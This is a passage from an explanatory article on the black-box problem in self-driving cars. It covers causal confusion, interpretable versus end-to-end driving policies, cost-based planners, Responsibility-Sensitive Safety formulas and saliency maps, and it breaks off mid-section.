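# The black-box problem in self-driving cars and the demand for explainable, auditable driving decisions

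## What makes a learned driving system a black box

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. For more than two decades, engineers mostly wrote the rules these systems used to choose a path. Since about 2024, companies have increasingly used neural networks to make that choice. These are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on recorded driving. When one of these cars swerves or fails to brake, its maker can often show the network's inputs and outputs but may be unable to explain why one led to the other. Engineers call such a system a black box. A more exact term is opacity, which means that a person who needs to know why a system acted cannot find out from the information available to them. Opacity therefore depends on who is asking, since a developer has access to far more information than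 a passenger does.

The problem is as old as neural-network driving. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was testing ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) in a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the computer learned to match camera images to steering movements, and then let it steer. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the Humvee swerved when it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He needed extensive tests of the network's responses to different images to find the cause. The network had been steering by the grass at the side of the road, which was missing on the bridge.

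In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) explained how this kind of failure arises. Each network learned from a stretch of road less than two miles long. On the highway stretch, grass from the median always filled the upper left corner of the image. The further left the vehicle was, the larger this patch appeared and the more the driver steered right, so the size of the patch predicted the steering very well. Training put heavy weights on those corner pixels and left the centre and bottom of the image with little influence. On 32 test images in which a guardrail had replaced the grass, the network's steering error more than doubled, which Pomerleau judged enough to take the vehicle off the road. Adding random noise to the training images, a standard remedy, made the problem worse because it obscured the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass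 as the only clear feature to steer by.

### Driving policies, modular and end-to-end

The part of an ADS that decides where the car goes is its driving policy. A policy is a function, which can be written

π(recent sensor readings, the car's recent motion, the route) = trajectory

where the trajectory is the planned path, given as a series of future positions over the next few seconds. Some policies skip the trajectory and put out steering and acceleration commands directly. ALVINN was a policy of the barest sort: one image in, one steering direction out, with no memory of earlier images and no route.

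Engineers have built this function in two main ways. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes one of them, the modular system, as a series of separately specified parts, each passing its results to the next. Localisation places the car on a map. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction forecasts where each object will go, planning draws a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking. A person can read the output of each part. If the car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the object list, then whether the forecast was sensible, then whether the planned path left room. But the perception module is usually a neural network itself, so the engineer may learn that the cyclist was missing from the list without learning why.

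An end-to-end system uses one network instead of a series of separate modules. Engineers train the whole network to turn sensor input into a trajectory or controls. Training adjusts every weight to reduce the error in the final output, so the internal values become whatever helps the system drive, and nobody assigns them a meaning. In the pure form of the design, a person can interpret the camera images that go in and the trajectory that comes out, but there are only arrays of numbers in between.

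End-to-end and modular designs are less distinct than their names suggest. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules, as Waymo's does. How much of such a network a person can read depends on what passes between the modules, which may be a list of objects or a string of learned numbers attached to each object.

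Companies moved away from modular systems, whose intermediate results people can inspect, partly because hand-written rules cope badly with the endless rare situations on real roads. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) add that nobody has proved the hand-chosen intermediate results to be the best ones for driving, and that a mistake in an early module spreads to later ones. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company once preferred a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but dropped it because human judgements about driving were so hard to write as code.

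### Four sources of opacity

People who complain that a driving system is a black box may be objecting to trade secrecy, the size of the network, the lack of readable intermediate steps, or the difficulty of reproducing a past decision. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

Trade secrecy is the least technical obstacle to understanding a learned driving system. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* reported in 2016 that Tesla had not disclosed exactly how its Autopilot driver-assistance system worked. Outsiders could learn little more in late 2025, when Understanding AI got little detail from Waymo on how its model represents objects and could find no account of how British company Wayve's "safety expert sub-system" works. Secrecy does not obstruct a company's own engineers, and a court or legislature can remove it for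 others by ordering disclosure.

A network's size also affects how easily people can interpret it. Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, describes ALVINN as a small network with 960 inputs (a picture of 30 by 32 pixels), four hidden units, and 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Waibel gives the number of weights as 3,994 in his lecture slides, *ALVINN*. With so few, Pomerleau could draw each hidden unit's weights as a small picture and see, for instance, that one unit responded to a road on the left and favoured a left turn. He therefore insists in the thesis that neural networks "are not just black boxes". Yet even in this network, one hidden unit had a column of strong weights at the right edge of the image that Pomerleau called puzzling and could not explain. By 2016, the roboticist Hod Lipson estimated that a typical neural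 network had millions of parameters. What such a network has learned is spread across many of them, so disclosing all the weights would give an outsider, or even the maker, a very long list of numbers.

Whether a driving system has readable intermediate steps depends on its design rather than its size. ALVINN was tiny and had none, while a modular system can contain several large networks and still produce a list of objects that anyone can check against the video. Karl Iagnemma, then a research scientist at MIT and founder of the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, was referring to this lack of readable steps in 2016 when he called the output of end-to-end training "a fairly inscrutable function". Designers can address the problem by keeping readable intermediate outputs or by training the network to produce an explanation alongside the trajectory.

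The difficulty of reproducing a decision gets less attention. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which a company collects hard cases from its fleet, retrains the model on them, compresses it and sends the new version to the cars. A car that crashed in spring may be running different weights by summer, so an investigator who replays the scene on the new version is testing a different model. Some models also assign probabilities to many possible trajectories and draw one at random, much as a chatbot draws its next word, so the same input can yield a different path on the next run. The maker can address both problems by archiving every software version together with the inputs and the seed used to generate the random draws. An engineer could then, in principle, reproduce the decision exactly and experiment on it, but that is still far from knowing why the network made it.

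### Right answers for the wrong reason

ALVINN's reliance on grass was an early case of what researchers now call causal confusion. Causal confusion is the strongest technical reason to look inside a driving policy, because a network that has it can get excellent test results and still have a dangerous fault.

End-to-end driving policies usually start with imitation learning. Engineers record what human drivers saw and did, train a network to predict the driver's action from the driver's view, and check its predictions on recordings held back from training. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain how this goes wrong, using an imagined car whose camera captures both the windscreen and the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, an indicator light on the dashboard comes on at once and stays on while the pedal is held, so the light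 is on in nearly every recorded moment of braking. Because a light in a fixed position is far easier to detect than a pedestrian, the network learns to rely on the light. It still scores highly on the held-back recordings, which come from similar drivers and cars, because the light predicts braking there too. On the road, however, the network controls the brakes, and the light comes on only when it brakes. Since it has learned to brake only when the light is already on, it does not start braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard had been masked out, the same network would have had to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

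In the notation of causal inference, imitation learning estimates p(A | X), the probability of the driver's action A given what the network sees, X, in the recordings. Safe driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of A if someone set X by hand. In the recordings, the brake indicator lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, but switching it on by hand does not make a human driver brake. Observation alone, however extensive, is not guaranteed to reveal this difference.

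De Haan and colleagues use the dashboard only as an illustration, but they also produced the effect in experiments. In standard control tasks and video games, they added the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra information was better at predicting expert moves it had not been trained on, but it played worse. For driving, they cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two identical networks in the realistic street scenes of the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

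| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary so much that they would prove little on their own, but every measure of actual driving points the opposite way from the score on recordings.

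Pomerleau had run into a similar problem with training images altered in software to show the vehicle off-centre. The alteration smeared the lane markings sideways at the edge of the picture, and the length of the smear tracked the correct steering direction. The network learned to steer by these smears, which don't appear on real roads. A more realistic way of filling in the missing pixels cut the average steering error on 100 real images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

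Later researchers have named the most common forms of this failure. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and instead attribute the failures to the policy's own small errors, which carry it into situations its training never covered. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the problem is "a standing hazard" under either explanation, and that each instance has its own fix, none of which has been shown to work for another.

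Current training methods give some reason for optimism. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that after imitation, developers typically add reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and is rewarded for safe outcomes. A car that brakes only when its own brake light is on would soon fail there. But simulation exposes only the shortcuts that cause failures in the simulated scenes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open problem for end-to-end driving. It adds that when a model with language abilities drives better, standard driving scores cannot show whether the improvement comes from better causal reasoning or from a new shortcut through the language.

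A more direct test is to change the input and observe the output. *CausalVAD* (2026) feeds its driving model a false speed, either zero or an unrealistic 100 metres per second, to test whether its plan relies on the reported speed or the visual scene. The paper interprets the model's steadiness as evidence that the model checks the reported speed against the scene. This interpretation is questionable because the same passage says that a sound model should become less certain or make more errors when its inputs contradict each other.

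### The other black box

In discussions of self-driving cars, "black box" can mean either an opaque model or, as in aviation, a recorder that survives a crash. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) uses "blackbox" both for AI models that make driving decisions and for a proposed in-car device like an aircraft's flight recorder. The two senses are nearly opposite, because an opaque model hides the reasons for a decision, while a recorder preserves the facts around it. In automated driving, the recorder is called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), and it logs what the system did and when. Even a perfect log of ALVINN's run at the bridge would have shown only the image and the swerve, not the role grass played in the decision.

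### Who asks for an explanation

An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why a system did one thing and not another. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, in a legal and technical analysis cited by Zablocki and colleagues, say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The question that matters and the detail needed vary a good deal with the person asking.

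A passenger wants to know whether to trust the car and whether to do anything. Zablocki and colleagues report that explanations for passengers should be short and preferably come before the car acts, and that too much information can make passengers anxious. They also list "persuasive explanations" as suited to end users, which is somewhat concerning because an explanation can persuade without being true.

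Both surveys class pedestrians with passengers as end users, but an injured person has different needs. Omeiza and colleagues use a case from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. In it, a girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it. Molly and her family would want to know whether the car detected her, when, and what it did about it. They would also want an identifiable person or company to answer for the result.

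An engineer needs explanations to repair the system. The engineer asks which parts of the image drove the output and in what kinds of scene the policy fails, and can use technical answers that would mean nothing to Molly. A crash investigator works at the same level of detail but on a single event, and needs the car's observations and actions in order, the exact software version, and a faithful account of the cause, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output.

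A regulator cares less about any one decision than about the conditions under which the whole driving policy is safe, how its maker tested it, and on what data. A court has to assign liability, so it may need both an account of the crash and a general explanation of the system. Zablocki and colleagues expect that a lawsuit could require full or partial disclosure of source code, training data and performance analyses, along with a plain statement of what the training rewarded. Such material would take experts weeks to review and would be useless to a passenger.

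### Where end-to-end driving is in use

As of December 2026, most of the best-known driving systems use end-to-end training, but their designs differ in how much of the system a person can read. Waymo, which has the largest driverless service in the United States, had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles as of August (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

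Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras and an end-to-end network, announced on December 2 that they had passed 10 million autonomous miles. The company did not say whether that includes miles with a human supervisor. Its count of unsupervised miles had just passed one million in early September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. An independent tracker using crowd-sourced and public data estimates the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally.

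Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in London on September 3, with a licensed driver at the wheel (Wayve, 2026). The trial covers up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

End-to-end driving is also used in privately owned cars, where the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has used it since 2024, when version 12 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. In March 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez listed Rivian and Mercedes-Benz, which is working with the chipmaker Nvidia, among the companies preparing similar products.

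## The case for driving systems that can be inspected by design

One answer to opacity is to require driving systems to contain steps people can read, rather than explaining an unreadable system afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general argument, writing mainly about courts, hospitals and power grids. Waymo now makes a version of this argument about cars.

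### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, so people can follow how it computes its output. The makers of an explained model leave its form unrestricted and its workings opaque, then add a second, simpler model that imitates it, which is one way to produce a post-hoc explanation.

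Rudin's main objection to explaining one model with a second is that the second must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are false, and a reader can't tell which ones. Even a perfect match would not be enough, because two models can produce the same predictions in different ways. Rudin's example is a tool that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions using race, which the tool never used. Someone could make the same mistake with ALVINN by explaining that it followed the lane markings on the highway, a false explanation that would still have predicted its steering well.

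Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 factors as input. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results let the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions by more than that difference.

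She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For cars, the weaker rule would require the maker of an end-to-end system to build or test an inspectable alternative and publish the comparison.

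Rudin's argument is strongest for the part of driving that comes after perception, when the scene has become a list of objects with positions and speeds. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful entries, such as ages and arrest counts, whereas a car starts from millions of pixels and laser returns. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Bellone, Sell and Soe divide driving in much the same way in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*. They consider a fully transparent car impractical and recommend readable rules for decisions such as lane changes, with neural networks kept for detecting objects.

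Rudin also describes a medical network that had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, a shortcut much like ALVINN's reliance on grass. She concedes that an explanation of the network would have exposed the fault, as would an interpretable model. Engineers looking for shortcuts may therefore find explanations useful even when they are too unreliable for a court.

### Waymo's middle course

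Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, is the company's fullest public account of how its cars make driving decisions. A fast network combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings and outputs objects along with embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. Both feed a third network, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

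Waymo trains its driving system end to end, and embeddings carry information freely between the parts. The system also produces structured representations of objects, their attributes, and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these readable outputs to check plans while the car is driving, run realistic simulations, and grade the driving during training. A separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory the network generates.

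The readable outputs make testing easier. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single undivided network is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo has to make its system safe and prove that it is. Engineers can test a part separately if they know its job, for instance by listing everything in a recorded scene and checking whether the fast network found it all.

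But the car does not necessarily act on the readable output. The planner in a classic modular system receives only the object list, whereas Waymo's World Decoder also receives embeddings. The list could include a cyclist while the plan depended on something else in the embeddings, or it could omit a cyclist that the embeddings captured and the plan depended on. The list is useful because it shows an investigator which objects the system reported, but it doesn't explain why the system chose its plan.

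Waymo argued publicly for this design on August 26, 2026. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, wrote that networks that turn pixels directly into steering commands risk "black box failures" because people can hardly see how they produce those commands. He called the validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale. This layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. He also told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates.

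Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion. As Axios notes, the standards it wants regulators and rivals to adopt would favour a company with more than 15 years of testing, and would be harder to meet for newer firms that rely on end-to-end networks. The earlier disclosure also had a commercial context, as it followed several incidents in which Waymo cars killed pets. A spokesperson told Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, that the company was not responding to bad press. Waymo may still be right, and it has more driverless experience than anyone else. But neither the post nor the interview gives figures comparing the two kinds of system, so outsiders have to take the central claim on trust.

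The validation layer may be hard to inspect, and it may not be independent of the system it checks. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a learned checker rejects a path, its decision may be as hard to explain as the driver's. According to the 2025 account, the World Decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the trajectories, so the layer appears to rely partly on the network it is checking. If that network misses a pedestrian, a checker working from the same list of objects will miss the pedestrian too. Checks against traffic law also miss some violations, and Waymo has had to recall its software because cars drove past stopped school buses.

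### Planners that score every path

In a second kind of inspectable design, the planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each one, and follows the one with the best score. People can then see the chosen trajectory, the rejected ones, and the score of each.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, built an influential example at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. Their network takes ten successive lidar sweeps and a detailed map, and produces a stack of cost maps seen from above, one for each half-second over the next three seconds. Every point on a map has a number for how bad it would be for the car to be there at that moment. If cₜ is the map for time t and sₜ is the car's position on a candidate trajectory at that time, then

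cost of the trajectory = c₀(s₀) + c₁(s₁) + c₂(s₂) + …

The planner samples straight lines, circular arcs and spirals that the car could physically follow, combines them with different accelerations, and looks up the cost of each.

The training works by comparison because nobody can label the correct cost of every patch of road. It pushes the human driver's path towards a lower cost than randomly sampled alternatives. The required margin is larger for alternatives farther from the human path, and larger still for those that hit another vehicle or run a red light. The network also learns to detect vehicles and forecast their movements, which gives engineers a second readable output.

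Zeng and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenes from North American cities and compared it with a network that directly imitated the human driver's path, a planner with a hand-written cost map, and a simple program that followed the car ahead.

| Planner | Distance from the human driver's position after 3 s (m) | Paths that hit a vehicle within 3 s (%) | Paths that touch a solid yellow line within 3 s (%) |
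|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
| Hand-written costs | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Following the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| Learned costs | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

Direct imitation stayed closest to the human driver but led to more than twice as many collisions as planning with learned costs. These results come from laying planned paths over recordings, in which other vehicles cannot react, so they are weak evidence of how the planner would drive on a road.

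The experiment also found that producing readable detections neither helped nor harmed the planning. When Zeng and colleagues trained the planner without the vehicle-detection task and without the extra penalty for breaking traffic rules, 1.42% of its paths led to a collision. Adding the detection task alone changed this to 1.40%. Adding the penalty, which trained the network to recognize which paths break the rules, lowered it to 0.78%.

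In this design, however, the cost maps and the detections come from separate branches of one network, so a cost map can be low where the detections show a truck. An engineer can see that the network assigned a low cost to a spot without being able to tell why. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by having the network first predict which areas other road users will occupy, then computing costs from that prediction. What the planner avoids therefore has to agree with the system's perception output. *QuAD* (2024) goes further by making the total cost a weighted sum of separate, explainable costs. An engineer can break down the score of a rejected path and find, for example, that it was rejected because it ran through space another vehicle was likely to occupy. Training still sets the weights, and a neural network still predicts the occupancy.

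### Rules around a learned driver

Another approach leaves the driving policy unchanged but sets fixed limits on what it can do. Bellone and colleagues ask, as an open question, how engineers might use the laws of physics to build a "validation governor" for AI drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the best-known attempt, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology. They proposed RSS partly because of opacity, writing that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason."

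RSS does not promise that a car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing about a neighbour who swerves into it. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Its authors start from the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and turn it into five rules:

1. Keep far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
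3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Each rule then needs a mathematical form. For the first, the authors imagine the worst reasonable case. The car ahead brakes as hard as anyone could expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and happens to be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes. The minimum safe gap is

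d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative, where

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will then brake;
- B is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the gap required. The formula only needs to compare the cars' final positions because B is larger than b. Once the two cars reach equal speed, the front one is slower from then on and the gap keeps shrinking, so it is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

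Suppose two cars are travelling on a highway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The RSS paper leaves the other values to regulators. This example uses a response time of 0.75 seconds and an acceleration of 3.8 m/s², which match one of the settings in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023). The rear car brakes at 6 m/s². *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model with this braking rate, based on a United Nations regulation for automated vehicles. The front car's maximum braking rate, 8 m/s², is an assumption.

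- Distance before braking: 25 × 0.75 + ½ × 3.8 × 0.75² = 19.82 m
- Speed when braking starts: 25 + 3.8 × 0.75 = 27.85 m/s
- Rear car's braking distance: 27.85² / 12 = 64.64 m
- Front car's stopping distance: 25² / 16 = 39.06 m
- Minimum gap: 19.82 + 64.64 − 39.06 = 45.4 m

If the gap falls to 40 metres, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". For the next 0.75 seconds the car may do anything except accelerate at more than 3.8 m/s², and after that it must brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, because every collision is preceded by a dangerous moment, and a proper response begun at that moment always ends with the gap restored or the car stopped.

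The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap rises to 53.2 metres, and a car following at 45.4 metres may hit it. Assuming ever harder braking does not solve the problem, because every car ahead would eventually have to be treated as a stationary wall. The gap in the example would then be 84.5 metres, and traffic could not flow normally.

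RSS applies to any driver, so a company can add it to an opaque driving system. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learned system drives while a switch monitors the RSS condition. Whenever the condition fails, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The learned system resumes control when the condition holds again with some margin.

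Mobileye has a commercial interest here, since its researchers argued that self-driving cars can succeed only if industry and regulators adopt a formal safety model. The company also plans to launch a robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*), which would make it a competitor of carmakers that buy its technology.

### What an investigator could read

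Suppose a car built along these lines keeps a full record, brakes late and hits a cyclist. The investigator can start with the object list, as in a modular system. With a cost-based planner, the investigator can compare the chosen path with the alternatives and see whether a safer one was available. With RSS, anyone can put the recorded speeds and distances into the formula and find when the gap became unsafe. RSS also calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each road user, and the car obeys the strictest, so the record can show which road user and which rule made the car brake or ruled out a path.

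If the cyclist was never on the list, the record shows that perception failed, but not why the network missed the cyclist. RSS cannot help either, because its formulas apply only to objects the system has detected. The RSS paper treats sensing errors as a separate problem and proposes that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. A similar limit applies to the path. A checker's record can show that the learned driver proposed to turn across a cyclist and that a rule blocked the turn, but not why the learned driver proposed it.

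### Objections and replies

Engineers who favour end-to-end networks object that readable interfaces discard information, and Waymo partly agrees. Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. An entry such as "pedestrian, 1.2 metres per second" omits the position of the pedestrian's head and arms, which may show that she is about to step off the kerb. The numbers a network learns to use to represent a scene can keep such details.

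Waymo's reply is to add the readable list without making the planner depend on it. This preserves the information, but as described above, the list may not contain the reason for the decision. A better reply is that a list can be detailed enough for checking the car's decisions even if it is too coarse for driving well. Checking a following-distance rule requires only positions and speeds. Details of a pedestrian's posture help a car drive smoothly and anticipate trouble, but a coarse list is enough to detect that the car is about to hit her.

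The other objection is that nobody can write down human driving judgement as rules, which is why Tesla gave up trying. Thirumalai likewise prefers to learn what matters in a scene from data "rather than brittle human priors". Zeng and colleagues found that hand-written costs did worse than learned ones, but this was hardly a fair test of human rule-writing because the hand-written map had just three values: 0 for road the car could take, 255 for detected objects and 100 for everything else.

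Defenders of RSS answer that their rules are not supposed to drive the car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an independent introduction, describes RSS as "not so much about how to drive safely" as about breaking safety into conditions that people can check. A learned policy can handle the courtesies and compromises of traffic as long as it stays within those conditions. This answer works well for following distance but less well for traffic law, where breaking the rule is sometimes correct, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. A checker that encodes only the rule would block the correct move, and one that can interpret the officer's signals needs much of the opaque machinery it was meant to supervise.

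Choosing the numbers in the formula also requires judgement. *A Diversity Analysis* lists RSS settings with response times from 0.117 to 1.924 seconds. With the braking figures from the example, the shortest and longest times require gaps of about 18 and 103 metres between the same two cars. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) accepts that such values reflect a cultural balance between safety and usefulness, and suggests adjusting them to local expectations. *SafeCast* (2025), which uses RSS inside a network that forecasts traffic, instead infers acceleration and braking limits from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles. That makes the limits more realistic, but a regulator can no longer look them up in advance, and an investigator would need a record of the values in force at the moment of the crash. If the values are fixed and published, people who think 18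 metres is too close can object before anyone is hurt, which they cannot do when a network has learned its following distance from millions of recorded drivers.

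## The case for end-to-end driving with explanations added

Companies that build end-to-end systems, including Tesla, Wayve and NVIDIA, accept that one large network is harder to interpret than a series of modules. They argue, for somewhat different reasons, that it drives better and that engineers can still examine its decisions after training.

### Why one network might drive better

Ashok Elluswamy explained Tesla's reasons in an October 2025 keynote at a computer-vision workshop in Honolulu. CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) presents the talk as Tesla's first structured technical account of its driving network.

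Tesla gave up a modular system, which was easier to debug, because human judgement proved hard to code. In a post written after the talk and reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy describes a car approaching a large puddle. It can drive through the water or briefly enter the oncoming lane, which is normally dangerous, but here the lane is visibly empty. A programmer would have to specify how much risk is justified to avoid a puddle of each size, at every degree of visibility. A person looking at the road decides easily, and a network can learn the trade-off from many such decisions. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called these choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' thought experiment about choosing between harms.

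Elluswamy, like Dolgov at Waymo, argues that interfaces between modules lose detail, such as signs of whether an animal on the road is about to cross. In Tesla's network, he says, "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The training program uses gradients to adjust each weight, so a steering error also changes how the network processes images. When engineers train a perception module on its own, they reward it for detecting objects, whether or not those objects affect the drive.

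Wayve puts more weight on expanding to new vehicles and cities. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the host described the company's system as "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle", and Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed that this was right "at a very simple level". Kendall wants one model that can drive many kinds of car with different sensors, without costly infrastructure such as high-definition maps. Wayve also argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Understanding AI is not convinced that this sets Wayve apart, since Waymo's system also seems to manage new cities, and wonders whether Tesla and Wayve play down their systems' modular parts for marketing.

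NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is more critical of current end-to-end driving. It says that networks trained only to imitate drivers remain brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where they have few examples to learn from. It proposes a network that writes down its reasoning before it plans a path. The reasoning is meant to improve the driving as well as explain it.

Tesla treats opacity as an unsolved problem. Notes on Elluswamy's slides by captaincaptain, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list "Interpretability and safety guarantees" among the main challenges. Another is the size of the input. Seven cameras, each taking 36 five-megapixel images a second, produce about 1.5 billion patches of 5 by 5 pixels in 30 seconds. With maps, motion data and sound, Tesla puts the total at 2 billion pieces of input. The network must find "the correct causal mapping" from these to two outputs,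 the next steering and acceleration, but with so many inputs, a great many wrong mappings also fit the recordings. The blogger qwagrox points out that a network that steers around puddles may have learned only to avoid dark, shiny patches, in which case it would also swerve for a sheet of black plastic.

### Ways to question a trained network

The simplest way to look for such a shortcut is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described the method for image classifiers in 2014. To apply it to driving, an engineer picks one number to explain, such as the planned braking a, and computes for every pixel p

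saliency(p) = the largest of |∂a / ∂x(p, c)| over the colours c

where x(p, c) is the brightness of the pixel in red, green or blue. The derivative measures how much the planned braking would change, per unit of brightness, if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields the derivatives for all pixels at once, so the map is cheap. For ALVINN on the highway, it would probably have lit up the corner of the image that contained the grass.

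However, a saliency map measures only the effect of tiny changes in the pixels. If a network already registers a truck so strongly that slightly brighter or darker pixels make no difference, the derivatives are close to zero, even if the truck is the only reason for braking. A bright area over a truck also doesn't show whether the network responded to it as an obstacle or used its side to locate the edge of the lane.

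Extra decoders give more meaningful output. A decoder turns the network's internal numbers into something people can read, such as boxes around objects or a map of occupied space. Engineers usually train it along with the driving task by minimising

total error = driving error + λ × error in the readable output

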